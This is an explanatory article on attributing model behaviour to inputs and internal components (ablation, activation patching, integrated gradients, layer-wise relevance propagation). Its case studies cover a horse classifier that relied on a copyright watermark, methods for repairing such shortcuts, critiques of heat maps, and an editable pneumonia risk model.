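# Attributing a model's behaviour to its inputs and internal components, and using the results to adjust the model

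## What it means to credit a model's behaviour to its parts

In machine learning, attribution means scoring how much each part of a model contributed to something the model did. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training on examples. When an image classifier labels a photograph "horse", an attribution method can score each pixel's contribution to that label. When a language model completes a sentence with the wrong city, a similar method can score the internal computations that led to that answer. People who adjust models use these scores to decide which data to fix, which weights to edit and what to retrain.

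Methods for scoring pixels overlap with methods for scoring a model's internal components. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups the methods for inputs, training examples and internal components under the same three techniques: changing them and measuring the output, taking gradients, and fitting a linear model that approximates the original.

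### Parts, baselines and replacements

An input variable is one item the model receives, such as a pixel, a word or a patient's age. A component is a part of the computation between input and output. A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights and passes on a new list. The numbers the network produces along the way are called activations. A single unit in a layer is a neuron. Transformers, the usual design for language models, also have attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. A component can be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a learned feature (a direction in the activations that often has a meaning people can understand).

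Measuring what a part contributed requires comparing the model with a version that lacks the part. Networks have no built-in way to represent absence, since a pixel, for example, always has some value. Researchers therefore have to choose a baseline, a reference value that stands for the part being absent. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defend this idea by comparing it to how people blame a cause by imagining its absence. They use an all-black image as the baseline for image models, and for text they replace the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network, with zeros.

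Ablation means replacing a component's value with its baseline and measuring what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two common forms. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. They slightly prefer mean ablation because an activation of zero has no special meaning.

Activation patching takes the replacement value from the same model running on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure for non-experts using two prompts and three forward passes, or runs of the model from input to output. The first pass runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The second runs "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation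 at one layer and one word position with the saved Eiffel Tower value. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

Patching locates only the components that handle the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching the Colosseum prompt with activations from its Italian translation would locate the parts that track language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" would locate those that deal with the landmark. Components that handle what the two prompts share will show no effect, however much the model depends on them.

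### The question behind a score

Every attribution compares a model's behaviour with what it would be if something were different, so it is ambiguous until we specify the baseline for comparison and how the difference is measured. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to a patient's risk score for every year of age, and the patient is 70. Age contributes 1.4 relative to a baseline of age 0, 0.4 relative to an average patient of 50, and nothing relative to another 70-year-old, and all three answers are correct. Similarly, a black pixel scores zero against an all-black baseline, even where the blackness is what identifies the animal as a panda.

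Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual baselines (zeros, the population mean, a sample from the training data, a blurred copy of the image) and conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Some baselines are still worse than others. If an image with a grey square pasted over it resembles nothing in the training data, the change in output partly reflects how the model handles strange images. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this worry about tests that perturb pixels, and it also applies to ablating components. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching partly because values from a real run tend to keep the model closer to its normal operation.

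The choice of output matters about as much. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the logit's starting value. Accuracy is cruder still, because it registers even a large effect only if the model's answer changes. They most trust the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. But a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

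### Three estimates and what they cost

Write f for the measured output, x for the actual values of the parts and b for their baselines. The ablation effect of part i is

Aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i at bᵢ)

This direct measurement takes one forward pass for the unaltered model and another for each part, so N parts need N + 1 forward passes on every input, and no backward passes. That is feasible for a few hundred attention heads, but not for the roughly two million learned features that *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) typically uses.

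The cheap substitute uses the gradient, the rate at which the output would change for a tiny change in one value. A backward pass, the step that training also uses, works back from the output and delivers the gradients for all the parts at once. Multiplying each gradient by the distance from the baseline gives the first-order estimate:

Gᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ at x) × (xᵢ − bᵢ)

With fixed baselines, scoring any number of parts takes one forward and one backward pass. When the replacement values come from a second prompt, the model has to run on that prompt too, so *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) gives the total as two forward passes and one backward pass. As Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain, a gradient alone picks out features that could change the output, including features that were inactive on this input. Multiplying the gradient by the distance from the baseline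 restricts the score to features that were active.

A gradient can misestimate the effect of an ablation because it measures the slope only at the current value, and an ablation can move far from that value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the first-order estimate is 0, but moving x to its baseline of 0 changes the output by 1.

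Large models show the same failure in milder forms. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared first-order estimates with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion weights. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% of the range of true effects, for Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task, and 69%, for Pythia-410M on factual recall. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was 4.4 times too small. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, so inspecting a component itself reveals little about whether its estimate is wrong. The errors do cluster, however, and exact measurements on a few well-chosen components can remove much of the total. In a GPT-2 example from Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution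 Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, four components accounted for 80% of it.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight line from the baseline to the actual values:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 (everything at baseline) to 1 (everything at its actual value). A computer approximates the integral by taking the gradient at m points along the line and averaging, which costs m forward and m backward passes for all the parts together. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points usually enough to come within 5%. For internal components, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten. On the flat-topped function above, integrated gradients give the right answer of 1. (Layer-wise relevance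 propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, is another way round flat stretches.)

The scores for all the parts also add up to f(x) − f(b), so together they account for the whole change in output.

In the formula, all the parts move from their baselines to their actual values together. If only one part moves while the others stay at their actual values, the integral equals that part's ablation effect. Zhang and Wang tested this version one attention head at a time and estimated that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion weights. Exact patching needs one extra forward pass per head, so it is the better choice when the integral takes that much computation.

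### Two models with the same report

Suppose two models each have two parts, x₁ and x₂, which equal 1 when present and 0 at baseline, and both parts are present. In the OR model, f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so either part is enough for the behaviour. In the AND model, f = x₁x₂, so both parts are needed. Both models output 1 at (1,1) and 0 at (0,0).

Ablating x₁ in the OR model gives f(0,1) = 1, so the ablation effect is 0. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is also 0 at (1,1). Along the line from (0,0) to (1,1), both parts equal α, so the gradient is 1 − α and its average is ½. In the AND model, ablating x₁ gives f(0,1) = 0, so the ablation effect is 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is also 1 at (1,1). Along the same line, the gradient is α and its average is ½. By symmetry, x₂ gets the same scores as x₁ in each model.

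| | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect of each part | 0 | 1 |
| First-order estimate for each part | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for each part | ½ | ½ |
| Effect of ablating both parts | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of restoring one part, starting from (0,0) | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients give each part a score of ½ in both the AND model and the OR model. An engineer who has only these scores can't tell whether removing the behaviour takes one change, as in the AND model, or two, as in the OR model, where one change alone has no effect. Shapley values, which average a part's effect over every order of adding the parts, are also ½ each. The problem is that both methods summarise an interaction with one number per part. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, integrated gradients, does not address interactions.

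Ablation does separate the two models, but its scores can mislead. Both parts of the OR model score 0, as they would in a model that always outputs 1, where neither part matters. In the AND model the two scores sum to 2, although the output can only fall by 1. The table's last row shows that the OR model's parts do matter. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend considering patching in both directions. Putting baseline values into a working run shows which parts are necessary, and putting working values into a baseline run shows which are sufficient. They add that OR structures occur in real transformers, for example when disabling an attention head causes a backup head to take over.

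Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study how much patching one place at a time can miss. They take an idealised network with linear connections and allow any explanation that is a polynomial of degree three or less in the components' values. Single-site patching leaves 30% of the dimensions of this space of explanations untested with two components, and 71% with five. In 171 of 185 runs on three real language models, the interaction they predicted from the connection between two places was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when they patched both at once. But in one well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size. Interactions can therefore be small, but confirming this requires changing both components together.

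### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how well an explanation predicts what the real model does when someone changes its inputs or parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this into a condition:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the observed change in the output after an intervention, Δ̂ is the change that the attribution scores imply, and ξ is the tolerance. It adds a requirement that training must have covered the kind of altered state the test creates, since otherwise the observed change may be an accident of extrapolation. Over many cases, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes two summaries: the correlation between scores and measured effects, and the average absolute error. A method can do well on the correlation and badly on the error, which is tolerable for someone choosing where to look and much less so for someone deciding how large an edit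 to make.

An attribution can be faithful to the effect of one intervention and not another. Integrated gradients give each part a score of ½ in both the OR and the AND model. As a prediction of the effect of ablating one part, that score is off by ½ in both models, but the two scores sum to 1, which is exactly the effect of ablating both parts. *FlyHack* (2026) reports something similar after ablating every connection, one by one, in a vision model built on a connectome, a map of a brain's wiring. The attribution methods ranked the important connections highly under every baseline tried, but the sizes of the scores were meaningful only for the intervention the method was built for.

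Tests of attribution methods need baselines too. A common test deletes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how fast the model's output falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model, which method scores best depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Integrated gradients are among the best methods if the replacement is zero, and plain gradient maps are best if it is random noise.

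Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation. So a heat map that highlights the horse is weak evidence that the classifier used the horse. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model will be inaccurate somewhere.

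### What people change

Tuning, in the broad sense, is any deliberate change to a model, and an attribution report can guide several kinds.

- People can change the training data and retrain. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) covers both relabelling bad examples and removing input variables the model should not use.
- They can keep the data and change the training objective, adding a penalty when the model's attributions fall in the wrong place.
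- They can edit weights directly. In one simple text classifier that *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) describes, a user's feedback raised a word's weight by 20% for one class and cut it by 20% for the other.
- They can remove components for good, with or without retraining what remains.
- They can steer, which means adding or removing a direction in the activations while the model runs and leaving the weights alone.

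The aims vary as well. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) groups the uses for language models under better alignment, better capability and better efficiency.

A report has to meet different requirements for each of these changes. Permanently removing a component is an ablation left in place, so the measured ablation effect directly predicts the result, provided the edit uses the same baseline as the measurement. The effect of retraining is harder to predict because retraining can change every weight, and scores from the old model don't measure the new one. A network that has lost one way of producing a behaviour may also learn another.

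An attribution can also be judged by whether it changed what someone did. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) counts only decisions that people would not have made without the finding. By that standard, even a faithful heat map is not useful to an engineer who would have retrained on better data anyway.

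## A horse classifier that relied on a watermark

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Each photograph is labelled with the objects in it, from 20 classes such as "horse", "boat" and "car". In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used attribution to compare two classifiers trained on PASCAL photographs, and found that one recognised many horses by a copyright mark. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this mark at the bottom or bottom left because they came from the same online picture library, and apparently nobody had noticed.

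The classifier that relied on the mark was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design. It measures edges in small patches of the image, summarises them separately for eight areas (the whole image, three strips and four quarters) and feeds the summaries to a linear model. The other classifier was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision (a standard score for how well a classifier ranks images) of 80.5%, close to the network's 81.6%. The test photographs had the mark too, so the test score did not show that the classifier relied on it.

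Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the eight areas. A mark that is always in the same corner affects the same few inputs of the linear model, so it is easy to learn. The network had already learned filters for animals from ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses. The researchers named the flaw after Clever Hans, a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

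### Passing the score back through the layers

The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. A unit's share is its relevance, R. If unit i has activation xᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to unit j, it contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to j's input. Unit j passes its relevance down in proportion to these contributions:

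Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

The fractions for each unit j add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixels' scores add up to the output score.

A small network has inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Hidden unit A computes x₁ + x₂ = 3, and hidden unit B computes x₁ − x₂ = 1. Each unit would output zero if its result were negative. The network's output is f = A + 2B = 5.

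1. The output's contributions are 3 from A and 2 from B, so A receives a relevance of 3 and B receives 2.
2. A's contributions are 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so A passes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.
3. B's contributions are 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which sum to 1. The fractions are therefore 2 and −1, and B passes 4 to x₁ and −2 to x₂.
4. In total x₁ scores 6 and x₂ scores −1, which add up to 5.

B shows a weakness of this rule. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the fractions become huge. Contributions of 2 and −1.9, for example, give fractions of 20 and −19. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

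Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε × sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) × Rⱼ

With an exaggerated ε of 1 in steps 2 and 3, A divides by 4 instead of 3, and B divides by 2 instead of 1.

| | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| ε = 1 | 3.5 | −0.25 | 3.25 |

The rule loses 1.75 of the relevance. B loses half of what it would have passed on and A loses only a quarter, so the loss falls mostly on units whose inputs cancel out.

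With ε = 0, each input's score equals its gradient times its value, which is 3 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and −1 × 1 = −1 for x₂. LRP therefore gives the same scores as the first-order estimate with a baseline of zero in a network like this one, without constant terms. If black is coded as 0 and white as 1, a bright pixel gets a score larger in magnitude than a dark pixel with the same nonzero gradient.

For the Fisher vector classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues set ε to zero in the linear model and used the epsilon rule to pass relevance back through the summaries. They then spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, so these heat maps are coarse. For the neural network, they used the αβ rule, which divides relevance among positive and negative contributions separately.

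### Turning heat maps into a report

Each heat map covers one prediction, and a developer with thousands of images can't study every map. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heat maps of a class into groups.

SpRAy shrinks each heat map, in this case to a 20 × 20 grid, and links it to the k heat maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of images. Let W be the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and let D be the diagonal matrix of how many links each heat map has. The matrix D − W has one eigenvalue of zero for every group with no links to the rest. For example, four heat maps linked in two separate pairs give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes some of these eigenvalues small instead of zero, so the developer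 sorts the eigenvalues and counts how many come before a large jump. A standard clustering method then assigns each heat map to a group.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horse photographs into four groups. In one group, the relevance was on a horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. In the other two, it was on the copyright mark, with portrait-oriented photographs in one group and landscape-oriented photographs in the other. Sorting the photographs themselves gave one large group, as did sorting the neural network's heat maps.

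SpRAy can also rank classes by how clearly their heat maps separate into clusters. "Horse" ranked first among the 20 classes for the Fisher vector classifier, which would have given a developer who didn't know about the copyright mark a reason to inspect that class. A person still has to judge whether relying on a feature is a flaw, as with the mark, or acceptable, as with a rider.

The neural network also had a flaw. It accepts only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain blue strips of sky, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, but they found it with SpRAy. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output.

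### Removing the mark and pasting it in

When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the mark from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the mark onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the mark left the neural network's prediction and heat map almost unchanged.

These edits are individual examples, but the researchers also compared recall (the share of horses a classifier finds) on photographs with and without the mark across the whole test set. The Fisher vector classifier had considerably higher recall with the mark, and the network's recall was about the same. This comparison is weaker evidence than an edit, because photographs from one picture library may be alike in other ways. For example, both classifiers had higher recall on photographs with hurdles, but the network's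 heat maps showed relevance on horses in mid-jump, not on the hurdles. The network still serves as a control for the mark, because it should also have had higher recall on the marked photographs if they were simply easier.

### Repairing the model

The obvious repair is to delete the marked photographs, which make up a fifth of the horse images, and retrain. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) point out that this also discards any useful information in those photographs, and that retraining may be expensive. They extended SpRAy to datasets as large as ImageNet and proposed two alternatives, which they call class artifact compensation (ClArC).

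Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artifact to training images of every class and then continues training. If cars and sheep have the mark as often as horses do, the mark no longer helps to identify a horse, and the model has to use something else.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) needs almost no training. The developer collects images with and without the artifact and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at one layer. The classifier's weights give a direction v, scaled to length 1, that represents the artifact. An added step in the model suppresses the activation along v. The simplest version replaces the activation a with a − (v·a)v, which ablates one direction while the model runs. This may damage the model's performance if v also carries useful information. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, 2024) proposes a variant that applies the correction only under certain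 conditions, which reduced the damage on bird images and skin-lesion photographs.

Another approach uses the heat map as a training target. A person marks the irrelevant region of each image with a mask m, and training minimises the usual error plus a penalty:

λ × ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf‖²

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on any gradient inside the masked region. Anders and colleagues doubt that such penalties are reliable, since other researchers have altered models to produce arbitrary heat maps without changing their predictions. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, also worry that the gradient at a single point is a poor signal. They penalise the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of the image, which cut misclassifications by 20% compared with the best earlier methods.

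### Choosing which layer to edit

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) edit the weights directly and can work from a single cleaned image. They pair it with an image that contains the artifact, then make a rank-one edit (a small, targeted change to one layer's weights) so that the layer responds to both images in the way it responds to the clean one.

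Earlier work usually edited the last layer, but Yang and colleagues found that the best layer to edit varies. To choose one, they compute integrated gradients for every layer, with the artifact image as the baseline and the clean image as the endpoint. Every layer's scores have the same total, so the totals cannot rank the layers. Instead, they combine each layer's scores with the direction in which an edit would change its weights, and pick the layer with the largest result. They edit that layer, check that overall accuracy has not dropped too far, and repeat until the model gives similar outputs for the two images.

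In one test, Yang and colleagues added a pattern to some images of one class in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained a model on them. A model that does not use the pattern should be equally accurate on that class with and without it.

| Method | Cleaned images used | Accuracy without pattern (%) | Accuracy with pattern (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 94.42 | 100.00 | 5.58 |
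| Further training | 20 | 88.97 | 99.62 | 10.65 |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 16.89 | 17.12 | 0.23 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 76.77 | 79.34 | 2.57 |
| Edit to last layer | 1 | 96.65 | 98.88 | 2.23 |
| Edit guided by attribution | 1 | 94.29 | 96.15 | 1.86 |
| Edit guided by attribution | 20 | 94.30 | 94.42 | 0.12 |

P-ClArC closes the gap here by making the model almost unable to recognise the class. But the method may need more than 20 cleaned images, so the comparison mostly applies when cleaned images are scarce.

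Comparing the guided edit with the last-layer edit shows how much attribution contributes. With one cleaned image, the last-layer edit leaves a gap of 2.23 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.25 on ImageNet, while the guided edit leaves 1.86 and 4.17. For skin-lesion photographs in which some benign lesions have coloured patches next to them, the gap with ten cleaned images is 4.5 points after the last-layer edit and 1.5 after the guided edit. Part of the guided edit's advantage may come from being able to edit several layers in turn. Most of the improvement over the unrepaired model comes from the edit, whichever layer it is made in.

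The method also works only if someone has already found the artifact. For the skin photographs, Yang and colleagues manually covered the patches with skin from elsewhere in the image.

### Would the heat map look the same anyway?

Heat maps are most valuable for finding flaws nobody suspects, so it matters whether they depend on what the model has learned. A basic check is to replace the trained weights with random numbers and recompute the heat map. The random network has not been trained to recognise horses, so if its heat map still outlines the horse, the outline comes from the photograph and the attribution method. A related check uses a model trained on shuffled labels. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, note that Julius Adebayo and others ran such checks in 2018 and found that some methods gave similar heat maps before and after randomization.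 However, a method can react to random weights and still fail to tell one trained model from another.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder task of revealing an artifact to a user who does not know what to look for. They planted artifacts in training images, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and then tested feature attribution, concept-based methods and methods that rank training examples. All were ineffective when the user did not know the artifact, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also pointed to artifacts in models that did not use them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a measure for comparing all kinds of explanation method in the same situation, and concludes that some may be effective.

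Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested the watermark story with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the set. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had one, and in the third version none did. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested each network on all three versions. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a network rates a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph.

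| Training images | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks had learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal, while the balanced networks did equally well in every test.

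Clark and colleagues then computed heat maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and both LRP rules from the 2019 work. They divided the average attribution per watermark pixel by the average over the whole image. If the heat maps reflected the shortcut, this ratio should have been much higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones. It was around 2 for photographs with the watermark and around 1 for the same photographs without it, whichever version the network had trained on. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (measured by R²), depending on the method. Whether a network had trained on the confounded or the balanced version explained 2% to 3%. Someone looking at these heat maps could hardly tell which networks had learned the shortcut. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network,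 gave similar pictures.

They also trained and tested networks on the same photographs with the brightness coding reversed, so that 1 meant black. The networks were about as accurate as before, but with the epsilon rule, watermarked photographs now had a lower ratio than unmarked ones. This is the same bias towards bright pixels as in the small network above. The αβ rule still gave watermarked photographs a higher ratio, which suggests that edges are the cause. A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, linked the class to the brightness of the whole image. The AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when this link was removed, but for four of the five methods, the attribution to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was.

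Heat maps may still be related to the model despite these results. Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score, which discards whether the watermark counted towards "dog" or "cat". Signed scores might separate confounded networks from balanced ones better, because a confounded network should count the watermark towards "dog" fairly consistently and a balanced network has no reason to. The table also suggests that the watermark affected networks trained without watermarks, since their AUROC was 0.90 without it and 0.85 on the confounded photographs. A high attribution may therefore correctly describe what those networks did, though it would still mislead a developer looking for a learned shortcut.

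### Suppressor variables

An input can improve a model even if it carries no information about the answer on its own. Suppose we want to estimate a signal s from two measurements, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where n is noise unrelated to s. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly, and removing x₂ makes the model worse. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

A watermark lying over a dog's ear could act as a suppressor. A network trained on the balanced photographs may detect the watermark in order to subtract it and recognise the ear. A faithful attribution method should then give the watermark a high score. Clark and colleagues would count that score as a mistake, because they want attribution to find inputs that are statistically associated with the answer, and the watermark is not. They add that the usual deletion tests give better results to methods that highlight suppressors.

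Training a confounded network to ignore the watermark would help it on new photographs, but the same training could make a balanced network less accurate. The two networks' heat maps look alike, so telling them apart requires testing them on balanced photographs, where the confounded network has an AUROC of 0.79 and the balanced network 0.89.

### What remains of the 2019 finding

The conclusion that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the copyright mark would hold even if every LRP heat map were wrong. When the mark was removed from an image of a horse, the classifier no longer detected the horse, and when the mark was added to an image of a car, it classified the car as a horse.

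Clark and colleagues cast doubt on why LRP highlighted the watermark. It may have done so because the mark was a sharp, high-contrast shape, in which case LRP found the flaw partly by luck and would have highlighted similar marks in models that ignored them. Some of the evidence from 2019 counts against this. The same mark did not stand out in the neural network's heat maps, although this comparison is weaker because the researchers used a different LRP rule there. The boat images are better evidence, because the Fisher vector classifier's relevance for "boat" was on the water, and boats that stood out against it often scored negative. The blue strips highlighted around the aeroplanes were not eye-catching either. So LRP did respond to more than contrast, at least in these models. Clark and colleagues tested only small convolutional networks, and nobody has run their experiment on a Fisher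 vector classifier.

Either way, the heat map was useful for suggesting where to edit the photograph, and the edit settled the question.

### A cue that is missing from the image

Four-fifths of the horse photographs had no copyright mark, and a classifier that relies on the mark will tend to fail on those. The heat maps of these failures reveal little about the cause. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the mark from a photograph, the relevance in that corner vanished and the rest of the heat map stayed the same, so nothing in it showed why the classifier had missed the horse. The cat and dog experiment measured the same problem. For the confounded networks with the watermark in a fixed place, the watermark's absence was as informative for "cat" as its presence was for "dog". But in photographs without the watermark, the region where it would have been scored no higher than the rest of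 the image.

Bacha and George built a case where a heat map could mislead a developer. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images that contained sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often labelled the sheep in them as cows. For one of these errors, they used Grad-CAM, a common method, to produce a heat map of the image regions important for a class. The map highlighted the sheep. The problem is that the network relies on the red square to identify sheep, but a developer who saw this map might conclude that it has trouble with how sheep look.

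They instead look for the cue in the training images. For each training image, they compute the gradient of the network's error with respect to the weights and compare it with the same gradient for the test image. If the two point in similar directions, learning from the training image also affects the network's answer on the test image. They then take the gradient of this similarity with respect to the training image's pixels, which gives a heat map of that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heat maps highlighted the square.

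Bacha and George tested the method on CIFAR-10 by taking one more training step on an image with only some of its pixels kept. The error on the test image fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the 20% of pixels that scored highest, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%.

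## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could edit

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rule described the data correctly. Doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that these patients died less often than others. But hospitals would use the model before deciding on treatment, and asthma patients who stay at home have a much higher risk.

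This flaw is harder to catch than the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright mark, which testing on photographs without the mark can expose. The asthma pattern would hold in new patients as long as doctors kept sending asthma patients to intensive care, so a model that learned it would do well on a test set.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random patient who died above a random survivor, was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the variables. The researchers still rejected the networks. They could have dealt with asthma by retraining without the asthma patients, removing the variable or relabelling asthma patients as deaths, but they worried that the networks had learned other misleading patterns. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network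 might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have known to look for it. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing one weight.

### A sum of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model (GAM), which replaces each weight in logistic regression with a curve:

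log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log odds. Each f takes one variable and returns a number to add to the patient's risk score. Each f can have any shape and averages zero over the training patients, so β₀ alone sets the average risk. About one patient in ten died, which makes β₀ roughly −2.2.

In the model that Caruana and colleagues trained, age contributes −0.27 for patients under 50 and 0.35 for patients aged 86, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. Suppose that asthma contributes −0.3 and every other term is zero.

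| | Aged 86, asthma, fever of 42 °C | Aged 45, asthma |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Age | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| Fever | 1 | 0 |
| Asthma | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total log odds | −1.15 | −2.77 |
| Predicted risk | 24.0% | 5.9% |
| Predicted risk with the asthma term set to zero | 29.9% | 7.8% |

The contributions are exact because they are the numbers the model adds up. Setting the asthma term to zero raises both totals by 0.3 and doesn't change the other curves, so nobody has to retrain the model or guess at side effects. The probabilities rise by different amounts, 5.9 and 1.9 percentage points, because the conversion from log odds to probability isn't linear.

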